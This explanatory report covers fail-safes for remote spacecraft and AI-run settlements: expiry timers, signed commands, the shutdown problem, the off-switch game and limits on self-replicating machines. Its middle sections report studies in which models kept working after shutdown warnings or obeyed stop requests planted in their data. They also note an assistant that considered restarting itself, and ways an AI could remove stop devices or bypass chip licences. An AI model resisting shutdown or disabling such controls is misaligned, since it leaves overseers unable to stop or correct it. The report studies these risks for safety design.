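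The operators first tried a faster way to restore contact. By 1 August, several antennas working together had picked up the probe's faint carrier signal, which showed that it was still operating. The station at Canberra then sent what JPL calls an interstellar "shout", telling the probe to turn its antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team learned that it had worked 37 hours after sending it. Data returned on 4 August, 72 days before the reset was due. Because the reset was not needed, the episode does not prove that it would have restored contact, but having it scheduled let the team try a command that might fail without risking the mission.

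Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, orbited only 575 kilometres above Earth, so signal delay did not contribute to its loss on 26 March 2016. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs the morning from simulations and the little data that came down. After a planned turn, the satellite's star tracker briefly dropped out, which left the software with a wrong correction for the gyroscopes. The software calculated that Hitomi was turning at about 21.7 degrees an hour, although it was not. To cancel this supposed rotation, it used the reaction wheels, heavy discs that turn a satellite by spinning the other way, and this set Hitomi rotating. When the star tracker came back with a correct reading, the software rejected it because it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree.

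A Sun sensor could have exposed the error. But its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles at which the observatory normally worked, so it might have triggered safe hold, Hitomi's version of safe mode, when nothing was wrong. To maximize observing time, the project chose not to use the sensor in deciding when to enter safe hold. The wheels spun faster until they reached their limit, and the satellite then went into safe hold, using its thrusters.

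The thrusters made the spin worse. A month earlier, Hitomi had extended a long boom, which changed the satellite's balance, so the thruster settings had to change too. An operator at a support company copied figures from one program into another without knowing that the negative ones had to become positive. Nobody checked the result in the simulator. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that this check had been missed, and the settings went up on 28 February. They went unused for 27 days. When safe hold used them, the satellite spun faster until its solar panels broke off, probably at the base.

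People had time to step in, because the satellite sent clear signs of trouble on three passes over ground stations, the first nearly five hours before it broke up, according to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*. But the engineers had no specific instructions for that combination of readings. JAXA describes a design that might have saved Hitomi, in which a Sun sensor with a wider view triggers an earlier safe hold that uses its reaction wheels. That would have cleared the false correction before the thrusters were used.

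JPL requires that a protective response entered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft, except perhaps during a critical event. Hitomi did not meet this requirement from 28 February onwards, because the thrusters used in its fallback would have spun up even a healthy satellite. The fallback relied on untested figures, unlike Voyager 2's reset, which the probe carried out several times a year.

The longer a mission lasts, the more chances there are for a hidden fault to disable a fail-safe. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 1 per cent each year. After a century without a test, the fail-safe would have a 37 per cent chance of still working. If the craft tested it every year and repaired any faults, the chance would stay at about 99 per cent. Tests have risks of their own, but a settlement that never tested its emergency stop would discover a fault only when it needed to use it.

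### Permission that runs out

A command-loss timer responds to silence by trying to restore contact, whereas an expiry timer withdraws the machine's permission to act. Computer networks have long used expiry timers, called leases. A server lets another computer change a file for, say, 30 seconds, and the computer renews the lease if it needs longer. If that computer crashes or the cable breaks, the server can give the file to a different computer once the 30 seconds are up, without having to reach the first one.

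Leases are attractive over long distances because both sides know when a lease ends, so no message has to travel at that moment. They would lose some of their reliability at another star, however. A server can refuse anything that arrives after a lease expires, but operators on Earth could not withhold ore from a distant machine that kept digging. The machine, or a device attached to it, would have to enforce the expiry.

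The clocks on Earth and on the probe also have to agree. On a probe that travels for 42.4 years at a tenth of the speed of light, time runs about 0.5 per cent slower than on Earth, so its clock is about 78 days behind Earth's when it arrives. A renewal that expires on a calendar date needs a correction for this difference, while one that lasts three years from receipt needs almost none.

Some proposals for governing AI would give each chip a licence for a set period or a set amount of computing. The chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out, unless it received a new one with a valid digital signature. The proposals are mainly about smuggled or misused chips on Earth. They could also suit a distant AI, because the check sits beneath the software and does not depend on the goals the AI has learned. Processors are also the hardest parts to make in a ship's workshop, so the AI could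 not simply print unlicensed ones. But anyone with tools, time and physical access to the chip may be able to bypass the check, and an AI in charge of a factory light-years from any inspector would have all three.

### An expiry timer at Proxima Centauri

Suppose a machine at Proxima Centauri needs a renewal from Earth every year and stops after missing three in a row. Each renewal has an independent 1 per cent chance of not arriving. The chance of missing any particular three in a row is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, so the chance of a false stop over 1,000 years is about 1 in 1,000.

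Suppose the machine develops a dangerous fault in year 0. Operators on Earth see it in year 4.24. If they send a stop command at once, it arrives in year 8.48. If they only withhold the next renewal, the last one they sent could arrive as late as year 8.48. The machine must then miss three renewals before its permission runs out, near year 11.5. The table shows other versions of the rule.

| Misses in a row before expiry | Chance of a false stop in 1,000 years | Latest expiry after a fault in year 0 |
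|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically certain | year 9.5 |
| 2 | 9% | year 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.1% | year 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.001% | year 12.5 |

More frequent renewals shorten the wait. With monthly renewals and the three-miss rule, permission would run out by about year 8.7, but the chance of a false stop would rise to 1.2 per cent. No version of the timer can cut the wait below 8.48 years, because the machine at Proxima would notice a missing renewal no sooner than it would receive a stop command. The timer therefore does not speed up intervention when Earth can detect the fault and the machine still obeys commands.

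The yearly timer guards against a loss of contact. If the machine's receiver fails in year 0, no stop command will work, but the timer will run out within three years, before anyone on Earth can know about the failure. It would also run out if Earth stopped transmitting because of a war, a bankruptcy or a loss of interest.

A renewal is only limited evidence that the machine is safe. One that arrives today left Earth 4.24 years ago, and the people who sent it were relying on data that were already 4.24 years old, so they approved the machine as it was 8.48 years ago. If it had falsified its reports, they would have approved it anyway.

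### Outages that last

The 1 in 1,000 figure holds only if the misses are independent, which they probably would not be. Suppose that Earth's only suitable transmitter breaks down once in 500 years on average and takes five years to replace. The average miss rate is still 1 per cent, but each breakdown causes about five misses in a row, which is enough to stop the machine. The chance of at least one false stop in 1,000 years then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 86 per cent.

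The Sun blocks communication between Earth and Mars for two weeks at a time, on dates known in advance. If a Mars settlement used a timer that ran out after three missed daily renewals, it would run out during every blackout unless operators sent a longer renewal beforehand. They could not prepare this way for a war on Earth, which might shut down the transmitter just when the settlers most needed their machines to make the goods that Earth had stopped sending.

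A second transmitter reduces the problem if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two dishes that depend on one agency's budget could both stop transmitting in the same year.

### Forged and stolen commands

A timer that responds to messages is only as reliable as its method of telling real messages from false ones. To keep the design simple, JPL's 1995 practice did not require fault protection to guard against sabotage or operator error. That was reasonable for a science probe with a few cameras, but it would be hard to defend for a system that runs mines and factories.

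Digital signatures guard against the simplest forgeries. Operators sign each message with a secret key, and the machine checks it with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the onboard AI could not use it to write itself renewals. Each message also needs a number and a date, or somebody could record an old one and send it again.

Theft of the secret key is harder to deal with, because a thief could stop a healthy machine or keep renewing the permission of a dangerous one. If the operators discover the theft a day after the thief sends an order, their warning will arrive a day after the order, since both travel at the same speed. The machine could wait 60 days before carrying out any irreversible order, to give a warning time to arrive. At Proxima, that would lengthen the shortest loop by only 2 per cent. On Mars, a 60-day wait would make the order useless in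 an emergency, so the wait would have to be limited to a few hours.

Operators could also require signatures from any three of five separate keys. If a thief had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least three would be about 1 in 100,000. But if three keys were lost, nobody could renew, and someone would have to settle the legal question of who holds the keys. Over centuries, mathematicians might also learn to break the signature method. The machine would therefore need a way to accept a new one, and anyone who could forge the message introducing it would control the machine from then on.

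An attacker need not forge anything to cause a stop. Jamming the renewals is enough, so a shorter timer makes sabotage easier.

### Stopping part of a settlement

A timer that switched everything off when it expired would kill the people it was meant to protect. Spacecraft can already shut down selectively. If the voltage on Cassini fell too low, as it would after a short circuit in a generator, its power system was designed to disconnect all three generators, drop every nonessential load, restore the voltage and turn the essential equipment back on. Software would then reconnect the generators that still worked.

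A settlement could be wired on the same principle. When permission ran out, a simple switch would cut power to the mines, factories, vehicles, launch equipment and the main AI's processors. Separate, simple controllers with fixed settings would keep the air, heat, water and basic power going, but they could not handle anything unusual. If a fault that needed real diagnosis occurred once every 200 days on average, a 30-day shutdown would have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one, and the settlers would have to deal with it themselves.

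JPL arranges its responses in order of increasing severity where it can, and an expiry timer could do the same. A first missed renewal might only halt new construction, a second might stop manufacturing, and a third might shut down the main AI. With yearly renewals and a 1 per cent miss rate, the first stage would be triggered by mistake about ten times in 1,000 years, delaying some building work. Operators could therefore use a much more sensitive timer than if every false alarm stopped everything.

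The list of essential equipment would be hard to keep accurate. Somebody might run a new water pump from the factory's power line because it was closer, and stopping the factory would then stop the water. The AI could make the same change for good reasons. Once a year, the settlers could rehearse by switching the main AI off for a day and living on the simple controllers. They would then discover such connections while everyone was awake and ready to switch the AI back on.

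## Whether a capable system would let itself be stopped

This annual rehearsal works only if the main AI lets the settlers switch it off. Present spacecraft don't pose this problem, because their computers cannot represent the idea of being switched off, let alone act on it. A more capable system that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running.

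An AI that interferes with its shutdown resembles an animal trying to survive, but mostly superficially. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who compares such an AI to a rabbit fleeing a fox. The rabbit is alive only as long as its body keeps rebuilding itself, whereas a program can resume unchanged after a pause. A ship that made its own spare parts would be a little more like the rabbit.

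### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study the crudest correction, a button that stops the system, and look for a way of scoring outcomes that would give the system these five properties:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the pressing.
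3. It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds new machines or successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the problem to three requirements. The system must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. These requirements don't cover successors, which matter a great deal for machines that build other machines.

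Simply rewarding the system for shutting down does not work. Suppose it expects to earn 10 points by running normally. If shutdown earns 8, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown earns 12, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 avoids both problems, and the number of points it expects from running normally changes all the time.

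Soares and colleagues therefore examine a score that adjusts itself:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$U_N$ measures success at the normal goal, and $U_S$ measures how well the system shuts down. The correction $f$ is the difference between the scores the system expects if the shutdown button is pressed and if it isn't, so both cases are always worth the same to it. The system therefore gives up nothing to prevent the button from being pressed, and it shuts down when the button is pressed.

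But the system also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing the control software for a fleet of excavators, and making them obey the stop button would take an extra hour. Because the correction compensates the system for anything it would lose in a shutdown, it will not spend that hour, however much damage the excavators might do after the main system has stopped. The same applies whenever it adds hardware or rewrites its own code.

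The score can also lead to odd gambles. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it is worth 5 on average. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The system then values both outcomes at 10, so it builds the arm.

Even "shut down" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if it is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the structure safely might take days. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have also stopped, so a self-replicating machine would not count as shut down until all its copies had stopped.

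A useful agent has to be patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but Thornley's work suggests that this patience can also lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expects someone to shut it down tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent that. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. The problem is worse for long missions, because a probe that has to plan over centuries would need to be extremely patient.

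Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such proofs leave out the request to stop. An agent may prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. This requires the agent to care at least somewhat about what people want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn the idea that a request carries information into mathematics. A machine is considering an action whose value to a human is $u$. It is trying to benefit the human but does not know $u$. It can act at once without allowing any interference, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. A human who knows $u$ will let the action go ahead if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives,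 because

$$E[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[u],0)$$

where $E$ is the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

Suppose a machine could open a mine. The mine is worth +6 with probability 0.7, and −4 with probability 0.3 because it might destroy rocks that scientists value more than the ore. Acting alone is worth $0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 4 = 3.0$. Deferring to a human is worth $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$, since the human would stop the machine in the bad case. The machine therefore gains 1.2 by leaving the human able to switch it off.

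The result depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the off switch were pressed at random, the machine would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

### Adding the delay

The original game has no delay. This report extends it by assuming that waiting for an answer lowers the machine's payoff by $c$, so deferring is worth $4.2 - c$. If $c$ is above 1.2, the machine no longer has a reason to defer.

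This assumes above all that the human always judges correctly. It also assumes that the machine's probabilities are accurate, that it learns nothing while it waits, that it incurs the loss whatever the answer, and that the mine is worth as much later as it is now.

If waiting loses 0.01 units of value a day, a system on Mars would lose about 0.0003 by asking Earth when the planets are farthest apart, which is negligible. A system at Proxima Centauri would lose about 31, over 25 times what the answer is worth.

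The more often the human is wrong, the less the machine should accept losing by waiting. If the human is wrong a share $q$ of the time, deferring is worth $4.2 - 5.4q$ before subtracting the loss from waiting. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the machine should defer only if the loss from waiting is at most 0.66, and above about 22 per cent it should not defer even without delay. Distance makes mistakes more likely because the people deciding work from old data.

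Confidence also reduces the gain from deferring. If the machine becomes 95 per cent sure that the mine is good, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and a human error rate of about 3 per cent is enough to cancel it. A machine that spends decades studying a planet might well become that confident. Designers could make it artificially less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes a machine less useful. They add that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

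The game treats acting without asking and blocking the off switch as a single choice, but a distant machine could do one without the other. Suppose the mine's benefit or harm builds up evenly over 20 years, after which the mine has to close. The table compares the options at Proxima Centauri, assuming that the human judges correctly and that waiting has no other downside.

| What the machine does | Expected value |
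|---|---|
| Starts at once and blocks any stop order | 3.0 |
| Waits 8.48 years for permission | 2.4 |
| Starts at once, reports to Earth and obeys a stop order | 3.7 |

A system facing a long communication delay may therefore have no reason to ask before acting, but still have reason to keep its off switch working. That is somewhat reassuring for slow projects. It doesn't help when an action does all its harm on the first day, so builders might require permission from Earth for anything irreversible and accept the years lost waiting for a reply.

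All of this applies only to a machine that is trying to benefit its operators but is unsure how. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty does not help if the makers give the machine the wrong way to resolve it. In their example, a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

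### What present AI models do when told to stop

Researchers have tested whether current models comply with shutdown, but disagree about what the results mean. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) kept answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

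An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with three leading models and told them exactly how to comply, which eliminated the resistance. The models still did not resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

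Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. He also points out that the experiment tested only one kind of task, with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment predicts a catastrophe for humanity, the claim he is examining. They are less reassuring for a settlement, where one controller could kill people by misreading an unclear order to stop.

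*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a later study covering many more tasks, inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and observed what each model did next. It tested seven models on 150 software tasks and work sessions, using each of six wordings of the request at ten points in every task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

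Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on fixing software bugs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three sets of tests. Small rates still matter when many agents have to stop together. If a settlement ran 50 agents and each independently ignored 3.6 per cent of stop requests, a single request would have only a 16 per cent chance of stopping them all.

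In about 61 per cent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model carried on after the check had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine, so doubt about the sender cannot be the whole explanation. Many responses put the task first or described it as nearly finished. When the request mentioned that the computing budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry. A probe's AI could make the same mistake if it were told to stop because power was running low. Other failures look like confusion, since some models agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. A separate AI model sorted the reasons that the models gave, which may not be the real causes.

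The researchers first ran a smaller version without the signature check. They also hid false stop requests, which the models should have ignored, in the data that models read while working. The results for the command-line tasks show how hard it is to obey real stop requests while ignoring false ones.

| Model | Failed to stop on a genuine request | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
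| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

With the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on genuine requests fell from 23 per cent to zero, although DeepSeek's rose slightly. Operators could lose a spacecraft if it ignored a genuine order to stop a faulty engine, or if it obeyed a forged order to stop an engine during braking.

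Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for real use. The low failure rate in the developer sessions is therefore somewhat better evidence about ordinary behaviour than the other rates.

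The study tested only how models respond to a request to stop. A model that persuaded its operators not to send one would score as perfectly compliant. The models also got their goals from their instructions, so the tests provide no evidence about goals a system might have picked up in training.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal research assistant at OpenAI that learned a system update would shut it down. The assistant considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and, with access they gave it, moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but thought that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A good assistant on a spacecraft would also prepare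 for an interruption, so operators would have trouble telling useful preparation from the start of resistance.

### Three ways to keep a system stoppable

Training a system to accept shutdown addresses the cause of the problem. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without preferring longer games to shorter ones. The agents chose short and long games about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

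Thorstad objects that an agent with this indifference gives up a lot of reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers nine, an ordinary agent takes the nine, while an indifferent agent averages five. The loss could be greater for a probe, because most repairs prolong its working life. If the training carried over literally, the probe would have no reason to replace a worn part whose failure would end the mission. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a more radical version, in which the system's goal is to be shut down. Such a system might do harm to make people shut it down, though the paper argues that designers can overcome this danger.

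Thornley objects that a trained aversion to resisting shutdown may be too narrow or too weak. The system may have learned to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers thought of, or it may meet an opportunity attractive enough to outweigh the aversion. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this aversion only if the system were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, which he thinks Thornley has not established. In answer to a different argument, he also points out that present models often apply what they have learned to new situations. The *ShutdownMod* results give both philosophers some support. Most models complied almost everywhere, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.9 per cent in one kind of software work and 11.7 per cent in another. The two sets of tests also used different interfaces, so the type of work may not explain the whole difference.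 Even so, the two kinds of work are much more alike than a test laboratory and a planet around another star.

A stop device that is independent of the AI's software, such as a separate power switch or an expiry timer, works whatever goals the system learned in training, provided the system leaves it alone. But a system that can repair itself can also remove the device, even without any hostile aim. A switch that cuts power to healthy equipment looks much like a fault, so a repair robot might replace it with a plain connection. A system built on the self-adjusting score would not spend even an hour keeping the device working.

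Soares and colleagues have a more general objection to physical restraints. They think it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist its makers and count on it being unable to do so, since a system more intelligent than people might find a way around limits that looked solid to them. This is a good argument against relying on the switch alone, but not for leaving it out, because nobody can yet show that training has removed the reason to resist.

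Designers can avoid the difficulty of judging a system's goals by making it too limited to resist being stopped. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. It has no information that people can switch it off and no means of preventing them, so its goals don't matter. A flyby probe or a greenhouse controller could be just as limited. But more ambitious missions need abilities that would also make resistance possible. A machine that can diagnose an unfamiliar fault in its own power supply needs a model of how its power can fail, and a machine that builds habitats needs tools that could also alter a switch. Even a simple machine may fail to stop when told to. The Galaxy 15 satellite did not respond to commands for eight months.

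Designers could combine all three. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail in only one case in 1,000. But the failures would probably not be independent, because a system capable of resisting could often remove the stop device as well. If it always could, the combined risk would be at least one in 100, and safety would depend almost entirely on the training. Settlers on Mars could reduce this overlap by servicing the device themselves and keeping the AI's repair robots away from it. At Proxima Centauri, only the machines that the device was meant to stop would be available to service it.

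## Limits on how far machines can copy themselves

A machine that builds other machines must also build their stop devices, so a flaw in one device can pass to every later copy. Designers have therefore proposed limiting the copying itself by withholding a material the machines need, keeping the building plans from changing, or capping the number of rounds of copying. All of these limits are untested, and the case for them rests on engineering argument, arithmetic and comparison with living cells.

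### Layers of defence on the Moon

In 2019, Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* proposed six layers of safeguards for machines that would build factories on the Moon out of local rock. Ellery and Eiben modelled the scheme on the Royal Navy's air defences, which place several weapons one behind another in case the outer ones miss. The layers are central manufacture, salt supplied only from Earth, a central store of scarce metals, neural networks that cannot learn, no transmission between machines, and codes that correct copying errors.

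Under central manufacture, a single factory builds all the machines, and none can copy itself. Operators can stop production by closing the factory, although machines already at work carry on. Growth is much slower than with self-replication. A factory that made 1,000 machines a year would have made 13,000 after 13 years, whereas machines that each made two copies a year, starting from one machine, would number about 1.6 million. Ellery and Eiben consider full centralisation impractical because rapid growth is what makes self-replication attractive.

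The machines could copy themselves, but they would depend on others to supply salt and some metals. They would need sodium and chlorine to make strong magnets, clear glass and silicone plastics, and the Moon has very little of either, so Earth would ship them as common salt. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid metal buried on the Moon, through a central store near the lunar south pole. Without these, the machines could not make motors, cutting tools or the vacuum tubes that serve as their electronics. Earth operators would control the salt and local operators would control the metals, so either group could stop the copying by withholding its supplies, without the other's consent.

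Neither cut-off takes effect immediately. If the machines tripled in number every year and held a year's supply of salt, they could triple once more after the last delivery. They could also recycle salt or dismantle their neighbours for it. Ellery and Eiben point out that supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, which would create pressure to open more hubs, and somebody would have to guard each one. They also concede that the salt cut-off would not work on Mars, which has its own salts.

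Engineers would train the neural networks beforehand, and the machines would print them as circuits with fixed weights, so the strengths of the connections could not change with experience. This prevents drift but makes the machines less adaptable. Fixing the weights completely is also hard, because printed circuits vary a little and need fine-tuning, and a mechanism that can tune a circuit can also change what it does.

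The ban on transmission would let machines receive messages but not send them to one another, so they could not pool their computing power. Freitas and Merkle likewise advise in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) against letting different kinds of replicator exchange building plans, because mixing designs helps them evolve. But if the ban covered every transmitter, the operators would lose the machines' own reports of faults.

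### Codes that repair the building plans

Ellery and Eiben's scheme relies mainly on the two supply cut-offs and the error-correcting codes. The codes protect the building plans, which a machine stores as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A stray particle or a reading error can flip a bit, and without correction every later copy would inherit the change.

The simplest protection is majority voting, which redundant spacecraft computers also use. The machine stores each bit three times and uses the majority value. If each stored bit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five copies of the plans, like the Shuttle's five computers, and protecting the count of generations with the same kind of redundancy.

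A Hamming code gives similar protection with less memory. The version they mention, called (7,4), adds three check bits to every four bits of data. To store the data 1011, the machine would write:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The check bits make the number of ones even in each of three overlapping groups: group A (positions 1, 3, 5 and 7), group B (2, 3, 6 and 7) and group C (4, 5, 6 and 7). If radiation flips position 6 from 1 to 0, groups B and C will each have an odd number of ones, while group A will still have an even number. Only position 6 belongs to both B and C but not to A, so the machine can identify the error and flip that bit back.

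If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only group A comes out odd. The machine then flips position 1, which was correct, and ends up with three wrong bits instead of two. At the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, this kind of failure affects about 21 blocks in a million. Voting on four bits fails about 12 times in a million but takes 12 bits of memory instead of seven. Without protection, about 4,000 blocks in a million would contain an error.

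Engineers can reach much lower error rates by wrapping one error-correcting code inside another. According to Ellery and Eiben, spacecraft links typically have one wrong bit in a million ($10^{-6}$), one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) is routinely achievable, and one in a million billion ($10^{-15}$) would be desirable for self-replicating machines. Suppose the plans are 10 million bits long and the machines make 1.6 million copies. Nearly every copy would contain errors at $10^{-6}$, and about 16,000 would at $10^{-9}$. At $10^{-15}$, the chance of even one faulty copy would be 1.6 per cent.

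A checksum, which is a number calculated from the entire plan, can catch many of the errors the codes miss. If it comes out wrong, the machine stops building instead of attempting a repair. A 32-bit checksum would let through only about one random change in 4 billion. Freitas and Merkle also describe nanotechnology guidelines, which they helped draft, that recommend encrypting the plans so that any copying error scrambles them and the damaged plan produces nothing that works. An error in an unencrypted plan might produce a slightly different machine that could still copy itself.

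Codes and checksums cannot detect a defect that is not in the plans. Freitas and Merkle quote nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same error. They also quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comparing this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. Kowald's worn machine tools eventually stop the copying, but this kind of defect might leave the machine working well and still pass to its descendants. Inspectors would have to measure the machine's parts to find it.

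Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines learn or evolve within set bounds, but they are sceptical. They argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an "illusion of control". That goes too far as a general rule, since a partial safeguard is useful to operators who know its limits. But it is a fair warning about error correction, which they say may only slow evolution down.

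### A tail that gets shorter

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a mechanical equivalent of the limit on how many times living cells can divide. Chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which shorten each time a cell divides. Human cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions, a ceiling known as the Hayflick limit.

The machine would keep its plans in magnetic-core memory, an old technology in which each bit is a tiny magnetic ring. It withstands radiation well, and lunar materials would suffice to make it. It is also bulky. At about a million bits per cubic metre, plans of 10 million bits would fill 10 cubic metres, and five copies would fill 50. Attached to this memory is a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted round of copying. In each round the machine goes through four steps:

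1. It removes one cell from its own tail.
2. It checks a second counter, which controls how many offspring it may build in that round.
3. It builds a blank memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the plans into the new memory.

The machine has to shorten its own tail as well as its offspring's because, unlike a dividing cell, it still exists after copying itself and could otherwise go on making copies forever. Removing a physical part is also more robust than lowering a stored number, since radiation might raise the number again but cannot put back the missing part.

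With two offspring in each round, every machine becomes three, so after $n$ rounds there are

$$P(n) = 3^n$$

machines. Thirteen rounds give 1,594,323, or about 1.6 million. For exploring the Galaxy, Ellery proposes 24 rounds and gives the total as 424 billion, but $3^{24}$ is only about 282 billion. The larger figure matches the sum $3 + 9 + 27 + \dots + 3^{24}$, which counts the older machines again in every round. The 2019 scheme uses the same kind of sum and gives about 2 million machines after 13 rounds.

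How many machines a limit allows also depends on whether each one keeps copying itself. In an example from Freitas and Merkle that starts with one machine, there are nine after two rounds if every machine makes two offspring in each round, but seven if each makes one pair and then stops, and the gap widens quickly in later rounds.

| Copying rule | Machines after 13 rounds | Machines after 24 rounds |
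|---|---|---|
| Two offspring in every round | 1.6 million | 282 billion |
| Two offspring once, then no more | 16,383 | 34 million |
| One offspring in every round | 8,192 | 17 million |

Allowing two offspring creates a weakness because the machine copies itself twice for each cut to its tail, so the second counter has to stop it after two copies. If that counter sticks in a machine with 12 cells left, the machine can keep building copies with 12-cell tails without ever making another cut. Each copy that works properly can found a family of up to 531,441 machines. If the copies inherit the stuck counter, they can also keep copying themselves without another cut, and the population grows exponentially with no limit. Ellery compares this failure to cancer.

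The second counter may not be worth having on the Moon. If a machine builds its two offspring one after the other, 13 rounds take 26 building periods. Machines that cut a cell before every copy need no second counter, and with 21-cell tails they would pass 1.6 million in 21 periods, because each new machine could start copying at once instead of waiting until a second one was built. Making two offspring per round is faster only if a machine can build both together, or if most of the time goes to something other than building, such as a long flight.

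As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory. It would start when the machine begins a third copy in one round, and would replace the stored weights from which the machine prints its neural circuits with those of a network that only outputs its own weights. Circuits printed from these weights would be useless for mining or building. Ellery prefers this to setting every weight to zero, which would cut all the connections, because metal can grow fine whiskers that might bridge the gaps.

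This program has to detect the third copy without relying on the counter that has just failed. It also changes the stored weights, so circuits the machine printed earlier might keep working. The machine could then continue to build defective offspring until it wore out or ran short of materials, which would be wasteful but would not lead to runaway copying.

### What still works at another star

The supply cut-offs would be useless for an interstellar probe. A shipment of salt to Proxima Centauri would take decades, and a probe that found its own salt would not need the shipment. Builders could plan a central metal store at the destination, but a machine would have to run it. Ellery later concludes that, of the 2019 cut-offs and codes, only the codes would apply to such a probe. Builders could still fix the weights of its networks, but a probe would most need to learn in an unfamiliar planetary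 system.

By 2025, Ellery was arguing that layers of error correction, combined with generation limits, could prevent runaway probes. A rough calculation supports this for random changes to the plans. With plans of 10 million bits and an error rate of $10^{-15}$, about 2,800 of the 282 billion copies would be faulty, and a 32-bit checksum would have less than a one in a million chance of missing even one.

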